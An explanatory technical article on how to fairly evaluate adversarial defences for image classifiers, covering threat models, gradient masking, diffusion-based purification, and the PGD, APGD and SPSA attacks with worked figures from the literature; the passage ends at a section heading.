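# Testing adversarial defences with PGD, SPSA and the Square attack: what a fair robustness test requires

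## What does robust accuracy measure, and what does a purification defence do?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list; its answer is the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person still sees the same thing in it, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have known since 2013 that such pictures are easy to make, and they have proposed many defences. They test a defence by attacking it, which means altering each image in a test set, within a fixed limit, to try to make the defended system mislabel it. The share of these images that the system still labels correctly is its robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images are unaltered.

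A network can be highly accurate on clean images and still have zero robust accuracy. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, tested an ordinary, undefended network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.80% of the clean images correctly and 0.00% of the attacked ones.

### The threat model

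Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what queries they may make to the system, and how far they may alter the input. The limit on alteration is called the perturbation budget, ε, and must be stated with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change.

Most work in the field measures the size of an attack's changes with one of two norms. Let δ be the list of changes to an image's colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps on which computers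 store images. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or change every value equally by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps.

Both budgets are conventions. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) fix them for CIFAR-10 on their public leaderboard of defences, reasoning that such small changes should not alter the true label. They also concede that robustness to these changes is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker outside the laboratory could rotate the picture or shift its colours.

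A white-box attacker has the whole defended system and can compute gradients through it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), this attacker knows the distribution of any random numbers the defence will use, but not the values drawn at test time. A black-box score attacker can only submit images and read the output scores, which a white-box attacker can also do. Each submission counts as one query.

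### A worst case that nobody can compute

The quantity a defender would like to know is a worst case. Let Δ be the set of allowed changes, so that Δ contains every δ whose norm is at most ε, and let the test set hold n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. Then

R* = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ the system labels xᵢ + δ as yᵢ ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum makes this a strict test, since an image counts only if every allowed change leaves its label correct.

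Nobody can check every allowed change. Even if the attacker keeps to whole brightness steps, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, and the number of candidate pictures runs to some 3,780 digits. Cleverness does not rescue the calculation in general, because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. So testers run an attack A, which proposes one change δᵢ for each image, and they report

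R(A) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ the system labels xᵢ + δᵢ as yᵢ ].

This measured figure is what published tables list as robust accuracy. It can never fall below R*. If the attack's one candidate causes an error, the image is lost under both formulas; if the candidate fails, some other member of Δ may still succeed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, and how close it comes to R* depends on how good the attack was. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove a lower bound, though often one far too low to be informative.)

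High robust accuracy can mean either that the defence works or that the attack was too weak. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss a particular attack causes "obscurity". A defence with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. The difference can be large. PixelDefend, an early defence that cleaned images with a generative model, classified 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the kind of attack its inventors had used. A stronger attack reduced the same defence's accuracy to below 10%.

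When a tester runs several attacks, an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose a defence labels ten clean images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1, 2, 3 and 4, so A alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B breaks images 4, 5 and 6, so B alone gives 70%. Image 4 falls to both, so together they break six images, and the correct figure is 40%. Averaging the two results would wrongly give 65%. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. AutoAttack, the suite they run on their own leaderboard, follows the correct rule by applying four attacks in turn, each only to the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

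Even the 40% is an upper estimate, because a third attack might break images 7 to 10, which survived the first two. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its defender has to show that no attack can work. Pooling the attacks also assumes that the system gives the same image the same label each time, which purification defences do not always do.

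### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks depend on a gradient. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label, and computes how fast it would rise with a small change to each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the picture back within the budget. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. PGD then fails to find them, and the tester records a high robust accuracy.

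It has several common causes. The loss may be nearly flat around the image, so the gradient is close to zero. The defence may also contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding colours to a few levels. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero, and at the points where the rounded value jumps, the derivative doesn't exist. If the defence adds random noise, the gradient differs from run to run.

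For purifiers, the most important cause of unhelpful gradients is long iterative computation. By the chain rule, the gradient through a hundred repeated steps is a product of a hundred factors. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a tenth, it vanishes, with only about 0.00003 of it left (0.9¹⁰⁰). If each enlarges it by a tenth, it explodes to almost 14,000 times its original size. Vanishing and exploding gradients are both of little use to an attacker, even though every step is smooth.

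Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Using attacks designed for those seven, they broke six completely and one partially.

Masking does not require an unusual design either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studies a classifier with an extra, fully differentiable network in front of it. PGD and the gradient attacks in AutoAttack largely failed against it, which the researchers attributed to masking. Black-box attacks can get past masking, but they too failed against random ensembles of several such models. One ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, well above anything on the leaderboards of the time. The researchers expressly did not claim a record, and took the number as a warning against trusting AutoAttack's results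 on randomised defences.

### What a purifier does: the case of ADP

A purification defence leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a purifier T in front of it. The purifier is a generative model, a network trained to model natural images. It turns the input image x into a cleaned image T(x), which f then labels. The defended system is f(T(x)), and a fair white-box test has to attack both parts together.

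The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples. This works mostly against the kind of change used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes that kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack. Purification is appealing because a purifier is trained without any attacks and can, in principle, protect any existing classifier without retraining.

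Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), the method of Yoon and colleagues, is a fairly simple purification defence. It is built around a network s(x) that estimates what is known in statistics as the score, the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable as a natural image. (This score is unrelated to the classifier's output scores.) The network learns by denoising. During training, it receives images with added Gaussian noise and predicts the direction back to the originals.

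1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the incoming picture: x₀ = x + z, where each entry of z has standard deviation 0.25.
2. Move along the score: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ · s(xₜ₋₁). To set the step size α, the method makes a minute trial step, measures how much the score changes, and infers how far away the nearest clean image lies. It then goes about 5% of that distance.
3. Stop when the score has almost vanished or a maximum number of steps is up, and give the result to the classifier.
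4. Do all of this ten times with new noise, average the ten sets of class probabilities, and answer with the label whose average is highest.

The first step adds noise about eight times as large as the biggest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. This noise is meant to mask the attacker's carefully chosen pattern, and it also makes the image resemble those the score network trained on. The defence lowers clean accuracy from 95.80% for the classifier alone to 86.14%.

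Yoon and colleagues added the noise because the fully deterministic version failed against an attack that estimates the gradient of the whole procedure. The noise may wash out the perturbation, as intended, but it also makes the attacker's information noisier, which alone would raise the measured accuracy without making the system any safer. They acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the repeated passes through a network might obfuscate gradients.

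### DiffPure

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which has two processes. The forward process gradually turns an image into pure noise as time t goes from 0 to 1. The reverse process, which is learned, starts from noise and gradually removes it to produce an image. DiffPure stops the forward process at a small t, then runs the reverse process from there back to t = 0.

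The forward part takes a single calculation. For a chosen time t*, the noisy picture is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the picture fades while the noise comes up. The reverse part is a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random push at every instant, which a computer solves in small time steps. With a step of 0.001 and t* = 0.1, DiffPure's main setting for CIFAR-10, that makes 100 steps. Each one calls the denoising network and adds new noise. The classifier labels whatever comes out at t = 0.

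Everything turns on t*. If it is too small, the adversarial pattern survives. If it is too large, the noise destroys the content, and the reverse process may produce a clean picture of the wrong thing. Nie and colleagues support each half of this with a theorem. The first says that the distributions of clean and adversarial images, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, only get closer as noise comes in. The second bounds the distance between the purified picture and the clean original:

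‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C₁ + γ(t*) · C₂

Here x is the clean image, x̂(0) is the purified image and δ is the attacker's change. The term γ(t*) grows with t*, while C₁ and C₂ are constants. These results explain the trade-off but do not certify the defence, so whether DiffPure works has to be tested by experiment. The first result does not guarantee that the distributions are close enough at t* = 0.1 to stop an attacker who knows the purifier. The bound in the second is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no purification, and even there it includes the full size of the attacker's change.

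### Why such defences are hard to test

Both methods are random and iterative by design, so they combine two standard causes of gradient masking. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use, and randomness.

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. According to Nie and colleagues, testers of purifiers before DiffPure mostly avoided this problem by using only black-box attacks or by using approximate gradients. Such shortcuts can change what is being tested. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) point out that when a purifier contains an optimisation loop, an attack that omits the loop or does not track gradients properly through it may be testing an easier substitute for the defence.

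A random purifier gives each input a distribution of answers, which makes robust accuracy less definite. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, note that the reported figure can then depend on how many purification runs the tester uses and which of the attack's candidate images the tester keeps. Randomness also means that an attack requires more computation, because the attacker averages over several runs of the defence to get a steadier gradient, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 20 runs of a 100-step purifier, one attack step on one image takes 2,000 calls to the denoising network, before any backward pass.

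Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes defences with random components, zero gradients or an optimisation loop at test time. They decided that no standard test could handle these features, which often make gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. DiffPure's results do not rule out this problem. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one based on the same diffusion model, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness improves robustness. It may, but a less random system is also easier to attack well, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

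Nie and colleagues originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with t* = 0.1, a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a fixed random sample of 512 test images. Clean accuracy was 89.02%. Among adversarially trained networks of the same architecture without extra training data, the best had 65.24% robust accuracy. They ran AutoAttack both in its standard version and in the version for random defences, with 20 runs per gradient, and reported the lower result. This was a serious test by the standards of 2022. They also ran Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, by itself, and it left accuracy at 85.42%. Since the gradient attacks had done more damage, they inferred that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking. That inference seems too quick to me, because DiffPure's randomness can hamper both kinds of attack, and a hampered gradient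 attack can still do more damage than a black-box attack that is hampered more.

The weak point was the gradients, which Nie and colleagues had computed with the adjoint method to save memory. This method obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and is accurate only as long as the numerical error stays small. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) re-examined which attack to use, and *ADBM* (2024) treats the original attack as flawed. Du and colleagues computed gradients through every purification step and reported a robust accuracy of 45.69%.

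## How does PGD work, and when do more steps help?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. How much it lowers a model's accuracy depends on the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the number of attempts. A poor choice of any of these can make the measured robust accuracy far too high, even when every gradient is exact.

### The update rule

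Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave PGD the form that most testers now use. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(g) )

where g is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, α is the step size, and "sign" replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. The projection Π clips every colour value to within ε of its original, and to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the usual step is

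xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

and if the total change δ has grown longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

Each rule gives the steepest increase in loss under its own norm. For a small change d, the loss rises by about g · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. If no entry of d may exceed α in size, this sum is largest when every entry moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the length of d may not exceed α, the best d has length α and points along g. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.001), the ℓ∞ step moves all three values by α, including the third, whose gradient is 500 times smaller than the first's. The ℓ2 step is almost entirely in the first value, which moves by 0.9992α. Neither step's length depends on the size of the gradient unless the gradient is exactly zero, in which case the attack stops.

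With a single step of α = ε, the ℓ∞ rule becomes the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with multi-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained and that had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps of 2/255, and 45.8% under twenty.

They started PGD at a random point within the budget, not at the original image. A restart is a further run from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every run. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they varied steps and restarts separately, with ε = 0.3:

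| Steps per run | Robust accuracy, 1 run | Robust accuracy, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

More steps and restarts both strengthened the attack, though restarts take a lot of computation. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than one run of 100 steps, but required eight times as many gradients.

Restarts are harder to interpret when the defence is random. According to *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), repeated attacks can lower such a defence's accuracy by chance alone. Even an unaltered image will probably be misclassified eventually if the system classifies it often enough.

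### How far the steps can reach

Under the ℓ∞ rule, T steps of size α move a colour value by at most Tα, so ten steps of 0.001 move it by at most 0.01. If the attack starts from the original image, it can use less than a third of a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The tester would report robust accuracy at 8/255 but would have tested only a budget of 0.01.

Four steps of 2/255 are just enough to move a pixel value from the original image to the 8/255 limit, provided the gradient never changes sign. A step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, because the attack needs another to undo it. A random start can double the distance, because a value that starts at one limit may have to move to the other, which is 16/255 away and takes eight steps to reach.

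The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 falls just short of that. If each value does the most damage at one particular limit of its range, wherever the run begins, about one value in eight starts too far from that limit to reach it. Twenty steps remove this problem, which may explain part of the fall from 50.0% to 45.8%. The same arithmetic applies in ℓ2, where T normalised steps cover a distance of at most Tα.

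*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers for tabular numeric data, found that PGD with steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM, which should be the weaker attack. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper attributes this to repeated clipping, which it says makes small steps ineffective on data scaled in this way. A simpler explanation seems to be that PGD could not move far enough, since ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of a budget of 0.3, while FGSM covers all of it in one step. The paper recommends setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, which lets PGD only just reach the edge of the budget.

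### Why further steps stop helping

Once the steps can reach far enough, the loss usually rises briefly and then levels off. Mądry and colleagues saw this repeatedly. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and found that the final losses were tightly clustered even though the runs ended far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD.

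The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs used the same algorithm and may have stopped short for the same reason. One possible reason is the fixed step size. Suppose most colour values are already at their limits, and the attack would be strongest if one of the others changed by 0.013. With steps of 2/255 (about 0.0078), that value's change goes from 0 to 0.0078 to 0.0157, then alternates between the last two. A thousand more steps of that size would get it no closer to 0.013, but halving the step size would.

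In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) measured how often PGD enters a cycle. If PGD with a fixed step size returns to a point it has already visited, it will keep repeating the same moves, so a tester can stop the run without changing the result. They attacked twelve defended networks with up to 1,000 steps of ε/4, starting from the unaltered image, and stopped each run when they detected a cycle. On eight of the networks, at least half of the images that survived the attack had entered a cycle within 88 steps, so more than 900 of the planned steps would have done nothing for those images. On two others, the typical surviving image used all 1,000 steps without a detected cycle.

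Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network. Most of the steps in a long run therefore go to images that the attack will never break, although it does break a few late in the run.

PGD can repeat an exact cycle only if the system is deterministic. If a purifier draws fresh noise each time, the gradient at the same point varies, so the steps don't repeat exactly and a stalled attack is harder to recognise.

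Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested whether the plateau is the highest loss an attack can reach. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on networks that included those of Mądry and colleagues. The loss levelled off at every step size except the smallest, which did no better in the end. An attack that adjusted its own step size reached higher losses on the same networks. The plateau therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a flat curve doesn't show that the attack has found every adversarial example. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports only a marginal drop in robust accuracy between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps, and treats it as a sign that accuracy has saturated. That holds for PGD with those settings, but a different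 attack might still succeed on more images.

### How APGD sets its own step size

The self-adjusting attack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed so that the tester has to choose only the number of iterations. It begins with a step of 2ε. That is long enough to carry any value from one limit to the other, so reach is no longer a concern. Each later iteration makes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z and then mixes in some of the previous move:

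zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(g) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here η is the current step size. Although the 0.75 is called momentum in APGD, it is the weight on the new step, and the previous move gets the remaining 0.25. For ℓ2 budgets, the normalised gradient replaces the gradient's sign.

At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. It does so if either of these holds:

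1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles, in which half the steps may raise the loss without any overall progress. After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

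The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of six points. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the 22 steps. With ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16 brightness levels out of 255. If the attack halves it at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step is an eighth of a level after iteration 93.

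The number of iterations therefore means something different in APGD than in ordinary PGD. The first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration APGD run differ from a 100-iteration run because the longer run is still exploring with large steps. Croce and Hein found that with more iterations allowed, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher. Extra iterations therefore help APGD more than ordinary PGD, provided the tester allots them at the start.

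### The choice of loss

PGD climbs whatever loss the tester gives it, and the usual choice is cross-entropy. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, z for each label and turns the logits into probabilities p that add up to 1. For the correct label y, cross-entropy is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i.

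If the network is nearly certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. In exact arithmetic this would not matter in ℓ∞, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component there. But the single-precision format that networks typically use rounds positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. If the correct label leads by 5 logits, the runner-up's probability is around 0.7%. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the network still gives the same answer for every image, but the lead becomes 500. The computer then stores the runner-up's probability as zero, and the attacker's gradient disappears.

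Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with 81.30% clean accuracy. The network's cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero for almost every colour value. PGD with three fixed step sizes, each tried with and without momentum, left robust accuracy at 78.94%, and APGD did no better. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD far more effective.

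One alternative is the margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

CW = −z_y + (highest logit among the wrong labels).

This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it doesn't convert the network's outputs to probabilities. With it, standard fixed-step PGD reduced the Atzmon network's accuracy to about 40%. Extra steps could not have achieved this with cross-entropy, because the gradient was zero and would have stayed zero at every step.

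The margin still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and adding a constant changes neither. Suppose there are three labels and the correct one has the highest logit:

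| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4 | 0.133 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 90, 70, 40 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.4 |

An attacker can also aim at one wrong label at a time. The targeted DLR loss replaces the highest wrong logit in the numerator with the chosen label's logit and slightly changes the denominator. In Croce and Hein's tests, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn lowered robust accuracy more than five untargeted runs did on 35 of 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted attack. The targeted attack used nearly twice as many gradients per image (900 against 500), but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, because these attacks level off quickly.

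*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a margin between probabilities instead of logits, and claims better results than the strongest earlier single attacks. A probability margin should share cross-entropy's weakness on networks with very large logits, because their probabilities hardly change with the image.

Cross-entropy has an advantage against random defences because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct label even after the label has flipped, which helps when the mistake has to persist under fresh noise. Croce and Hein compared it with the DLR loss on random defences. In three cases, APGD averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the defence, and cross-entropy did more damage than DLR in all three, by between 0.6 and 2.8 points. Cross-entropy also did more damage in six further cases, where the randomness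 had little influence and the attack did no averaging. A tester who attacks a purifier has reason to try both losses.

### Fixed and adaptive steps at equal cost

A fair comparison of attacks gives each the same amount of computation. The natural unit is the gradient evaluation, one pass forward through the system and one back, so five runs of 100 steps cost 500. Croce and Hein gave fixed-step PGD and APGD exactly this budget on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The version that most often did best was PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. Average robust accuracy over the 43 networks was:

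| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD was stronger than PGD with every loss, by one or two points on average. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss made a bigger difference, more than four points for either attack. APGD also beat the best of the six PGD versions, picked separately for each network, on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This comparison favours PGD, because a tester wouldn't know in advance which version will be strongest.

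The averages combine two quite different groups of networks. On most adversarially trained networks, the choice of attack hardly mattered. For example, the best fixed-step attack with cross-entropy left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.81% accuracy, against 44.56% for APGD. Their conjecture about gradient attacks holds up well on these networks but fails badly on some other defences. With the DLR loss, one network by Wang and Zhang kept 61.40% accuracy under steps of ε/10, 53.79% under ε/4 and 38.23% under 2ε. Each attack had five runs of 100 steps, enough to cross the allowed region even at the smallest step size, so the 23-point difference comes from step size alone.

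On this network the largest fixed step even beat APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that following it closely is a mistake, and that steps of 2ε work better because they are in effect a partly informed random search. All of these figures were far too high, since AutoAttack, which combines APGD with two other kinds of attack, cut the same network's accuracy to 29.35%.

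Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage. They ran APGD and fixed-step PGD for 500 iterations per image on seven CIFAR networks, using cross-entropy, and found PGD stronger on five. Some of the gaps were very large. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 70.09% under APGD and 59.05% under PGD. But Croce and Hein also tested one of the seven networks, by Carmon and colleagues, and measured 61.47% under APGD with the same loss, budget and number of gradients. For that network, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% under APGD and 62.02% under PGD. Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true value, so Croce and Hein's APGD result is better than both. Something probably went wrong in Doldo and colleagues' APGD runs, and until someone finds out what, the large gaps are poor evidence against APGD.

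PGD uses its step budget more fully if it jumps to a new random start as soon as a cycle appears. The 2020 comparison instead gave it five runs of exactly 100 steps, and many of those runs had presumably begun to cycle before the end. In the tests reported with this proposal, though, restarting early lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

A much broader comparison supports adaptive steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks, with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It measured the smallest perturbation with which each attack could fool a network, then scored the attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation budgets, to the best result from any attack. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best result on every image. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted forms of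 APGD scored highest, with 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack that ranked first in any norm used a fixed step size, though a version of ordinary PGD was among the top five ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues also found that the same attack can perform very differently across software libraries. One library's version of APGD scored only 77.5% in the same test. By default it made five random starts instead of the original's one, so it used up the capped budget before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, two versions that a tester could report simply as "APGD" scored 97% and 39.1%. The better one used the DLR loss by default, and the other used cross-entropy.

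If the loss has levelled off, the next hundred gradients may be more useful in a different attack. Liu, Peng and Tang built a method on this idea in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most additional images per gradient, until nothing more helps or the budget runs out. They built one combination for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 network, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases the result was lower than the best known robust accuracy, even though each component attack had only one start.

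### What a PGD result has to state

The name "PGD-100" gives only the number of steps. Readers also need the norm, perturbation budget, loss, step size, number of restarts and method of choosing the starting point. They can then work out how far the attack can move and how much compute it takes.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, lists most of its PGD settings in a table. The attack uses cross-entropy, a random start and 50 steps of 0.002. The steps can cover a total of 0.1, which is more than the 0.063 between opposite limits of the paper's larger budget, 8/255. For restarts, however, the table gives only "conventional or default", and defaults can differ by a factor of five, as they do between the two versions of APGD.

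The table also doesn't show which image the attack returns. PGD produces a new image at every step, and with a fixed step size the last is not always the most damaging. According to Cinà and colleagues, whose benchmark always keeps the best image, many implementations return the last one. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries never checks during a run whether the attack has already succeeded. Such an attack can find an adversarial example and then lose it in a later step, so the tester counts the image as robust.

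For a deterministic system, it is enough to check the label at every step and count any error. With a random purifier, an image may look like the best of the attack only because of chance noise, so the report should also state how the attack chose the image and how many runs of the defence it used to do so.

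## How does SPSA attack a model without gradients, and what do its settings do?

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) works like PGD but estimates the gradient. The attacker changes every colour value at random by a small amount, reads the output scores, and repeats this to estimate roughly how each value affects the loss. James Spall published the method in 1992 as a general way to optimise functions from noisy measurements. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack on defences whose gradients were missing or misleading.

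### The algorithm

Let L(x) be the loss at image x, and D the number of colour values, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw n random directions v₁, …, vₙ. Each is a list of D entries, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For every direction, query the system at x + δvᵢ and at x − δvᵢ.
3. Estimate the gradient as ĝ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(x + δvᵢ) − L(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ.
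4. Move x along ĝ and project it back into the budget, as in PGD.

In SPSA, δ is a single number that sets the size of the trial changes, though earlier formulas used δ for the attacker's whole change to the image. Each direction takes two queries, so an iteration with n directions takes 2n queries and an attack of T iterations takes 2nT.

The fraction in step 3 is the slope of the loss along one direction, and it mixes the effects of all D values. Multiplying by vᵢ and averaging separates them again. Suppose an image had only three values and the true gradient was (3, 1, −2). Four directions, together with their opposites, cover every combination of signs:

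| Direction v | Slope along v | Estimate from v alone |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 6 | (6, 6, −6) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, +1, +1) | −4 | (4, −4, −4) |

The four estimates average to exactly (3, 1, −2), though no single estimate is close. With 3,072 values, there are too many directions to try them all, so the estimate always contains some error.

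The attacker needs only the model's scores, so it doesn't have to store a long purifier's intermediate results for a backward pass. Uesato and colleagues used the margin loss and stopped a run once a wrong label's logit was 5 above the correct label's, which many runs reached within ten iterations.

### Trial size, step size and iterations

If the loss is exactly linear, δ cancels out of the formula and has no effect. On a real network, a very small δ can change the loss by less than the rounding error. A very large δ gives the slope between two distant images, which may be very different from the slope at x.

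A moderate δ can be more useful than an exact derivative. For example, a defence that rounds brightness to multiples of 8 levels leaves PGD without a gradient. If δ is 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, one of SPSA's two trial changes moves a typical brightness value across a rounding boundary about 64% of the time, and comparing the losses then shows which side is worse for the classifier. The trial images may lie slightly outside the perturbation budget, which is acceptable because the threat model limits only the final image.

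Uesato and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and replaced the plain step with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam is a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales it separately for each value. They describe images with brightness from 0 to 255, but these settings make sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. On the larger scale, a hundred Adam steps of about 0.01 would move a value by only one level, when the budget allowed 8.

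Adam's running average also reduces the noise in SPSA's gradient estimates. The average is about as accurate as a single estimate from 19 times as many directions, provided Adam has its usual setting and the gradient barely changes between steps. Taking the sign of each new estimate, as in ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, does not average out noise across steps.

### How accurate is the estimate?

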